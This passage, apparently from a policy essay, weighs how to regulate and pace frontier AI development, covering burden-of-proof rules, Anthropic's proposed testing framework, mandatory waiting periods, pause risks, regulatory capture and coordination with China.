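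This changes what happens when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose developers build 100 models, 20 of them dangerous. Tests show that 30 are safe and 10 are dangerous. The remaining 60 are in doubt, and 10 of those are dangerous. If officials must prove danger, they stop 10 models, and the other 10 dangerous ones go on sale along with all 80 harmless ones. If developers must prove safety, no dangerous model goes on sale, but 50 harmless ones are held back. Anthropic's biology tests, which by February 2026 did not support a strong argument either way, would have been too weak to justify either a slowdown under the first rule or a release under the second.

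*Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the American system for approving aircraft. Before a large training run, a regulator would check the developer's security and its forecast of what the model will be able to do. During training, the regulator and developer would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model once the experiments showed that it met the requirements. *Certified Safe* also recounts that drug approval began after more than 100 people died from a medicine sold in 1937, which the company had tested for flavour and appearance but not for toxicity. A law passed the next year made manufacturers submit evidence of safety, but gave officials only 60 days to reject a drug. If a product can go on sale when such a deadline passes, a regulator too overworked to review it in time has in effect approved it.

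Anthropic (2026) published a weaker scheme, the *Advanced AI Framework*, in June. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would test their models for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks, for loss of control, and for automated research that could worsen the other dangers. They would publish summaries of the results, report serious incidents within 15 days, and let an independent evaluator publish a review of their risk reports. To stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, an agency could assign highly rated evaluators at random.

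The agency could fine a developer, forbid further releases, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. OpenAI's rival proposal gives its evaluator no power to block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). But Anthropic's framework also offers ways to limit the agency, including an option that would let it act only on listed violations and not on its own view of the risk. The list includes missing reports, unqualified evaluators, and assessments that find a significant risk of catastrophe. If the company and a properly qualified evaluator both reported that they couldn't tell whether the risk was significant, the agency would have no grounds to intervene, so the burden of proof would stay largely where it is now.

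Stricter rules have their own weakness. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to say yes, and Westover expects that they would approve dangerous models. A reviewer who resisted the pressure would have to refuse everything, which would amount to a ban. Westover also objects that the plan would slow development only when the danger was already close, and that checking releases does not stop thieves from stealing a company's methods.

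### A limit on speed instead of a verdict on danger

A speed limit on AI development avoids some of this difficulty because nobody has to decide whether a particular model is dangerous. Leicht points out that a person can oppose most safety rules and still want slower progress so that legislators and network defenders can keep up. He adds that a moderate limit might spare the industry a harsher crackdown later. A developer could therefore win support for a limit from people who reject its safety warnings.

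Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before new models are allowed to help build their successors is a limit of this kind. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers would still have the previous model. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they do not independently confirm each other.

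Gould and Bostock compare this with Amodei's own statement that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Four months is well short of that. A company might also shorten the delay by making many small improvements that are not individually "significant", and Lifland generously assumes in the estimate that the wait applies to every one. But Amodei wants an agency to be able to lengthen the wait substantially, so officials could start with 60 days and tighten the rule as evidence came in. Westover would start with six months.

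An immediate pause would buy more time, but if the danger is not real, the harm the pause does depends on whether development could restart. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that rapid progress depends on investment, that investors scare easily, and that a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long collapse in funding. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long halt is unlikely because people won't forget such a valuable technology. Grace compares the worry to a person on fire refusing water for fear of never getting warm again. Investors could well panic, but companies would still have their existing models to sell, so a permanent collapse is hard to believe. A delay of several years is more plausible, and someone who expects AI to cure diseases should count it as a serious loss.

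### What Anthropic promises and what it asks of others

Anthropic asked for stronger regulation as the evidence of risk grew. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 the company could not tell what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws, partly so that stronger rules would remain possible. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify mandatory tests, and he acknowledged that AI might later need rules closer to those for nuclear materials.

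| 2026 | What Anthropic committed itself to | What it asked of others |
|---|---|---|
| June | To study, with others, how a credible slowdown could work, and to put substantial money behind its testing proposal | An option to pause that several developers in several countries would use on the same terms; a law on testing, with power to block releases |
| September | To admit embedded evaluators | Governments to require the same of its rivals; companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress; democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones |
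| November | A 14-day wait before using new frontier models for capability research; a pretraining delay of at least six weeks; a pause in general releases of new frontier models | A law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a 60-to-90-day wait, and limits on models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities |

The requests in the right-hand column are much larger than the offers in the left-hand one. Reporting on the November essay, Reuters wrote that the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 highlights the pressure developers face from investors. A sincere company might also offer less on its own than it asks of everyone, because rivals could overtake it during a longer delay. Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime, though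 he suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

The requests also became stricter. In June Anthropic wanted an agency that could block releases, which would have left companies free to use dangerous models internally. By November Amodei wanted companies to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and governments to be able to stop either. Lifland supports this power but expects that officials will have to make contested judgement calls, given the present state of risk assessment.

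Two details count against the charge of regulatory capture. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should be a floor that states may exceed in most areas, and that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company looking mainly for protection would want the opposite on both. But these are statements in an essay, and Anthropic's lobbying will be a better test if Congress offers it a weaker bill that includes immunity.

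### How a request can backfire

A modest request can replace a stronger one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reviewed AI bills up to June 2026 and found that modest measures mirroring what companies already did had become law, while the most demanding ones had failed. A developer that asks only for what can pass may get a law that changes very little and lets legislators feel they have dealt with the matter. The White House accord carries the same risk.

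In the brake example, suppose Congress has a 30 percent chance of passing a slowdown worth 20 units, and building the brake lowers that chance to 10 percent because the matter seems less urgent. That loses 4 units of expected value. If the brake works reliably, its net gain falls from 9 to 5, so it is still worthwhile. If it works only one time in eight, its net gain falls from 0.25 to −3.75, so asking for it does more harm than good. The developer can reduce this danger by writing the next step into the first request, as the Montreal negotiators did with their scheduled reviews.

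Approval rules can also entrench leading companies. A $50 million review costs a company 0.1 percent of its revenue if it earns $50 billion, but 10 percent if it earns $500 million. Westover also worries about favouritism, because reviewers judging complicated arguments without an agreed standard can treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. To limit this, Anthropic's framework includes uniform standards for equally capable models and quick appeals to a court. Karpf objects on a more basic level that the industry should not police itself, however sensible its rules. A developer can partly answer him by supporting rules it did not write, especially ones that would hurt it more than its rivals.

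Foreign developers may not join a slowdown. Suppose American companies would reach a dangerous capability in 12 months and Chinese companies in 21. If a domestic limit delays the Americans by a year, they arrive in month 24, three months after China. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. If that delayed them by four months, they would arrive in month 25, a month after the Americans.

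Nobody knows how large that effect is, but it can't stretch a lead of months into years. So the slowdown of many years that Lifland thinks is necessary would probably require a deal with China. Anthropic's condition that several countries stop together protects American companies from being overtaken, but it also lets a single government block the pause. The United States could start without China if it adopted a domestic limit that Congress could suspend if foreign developers came within a stated distance of the frontier. This would require a way to measure that distance.
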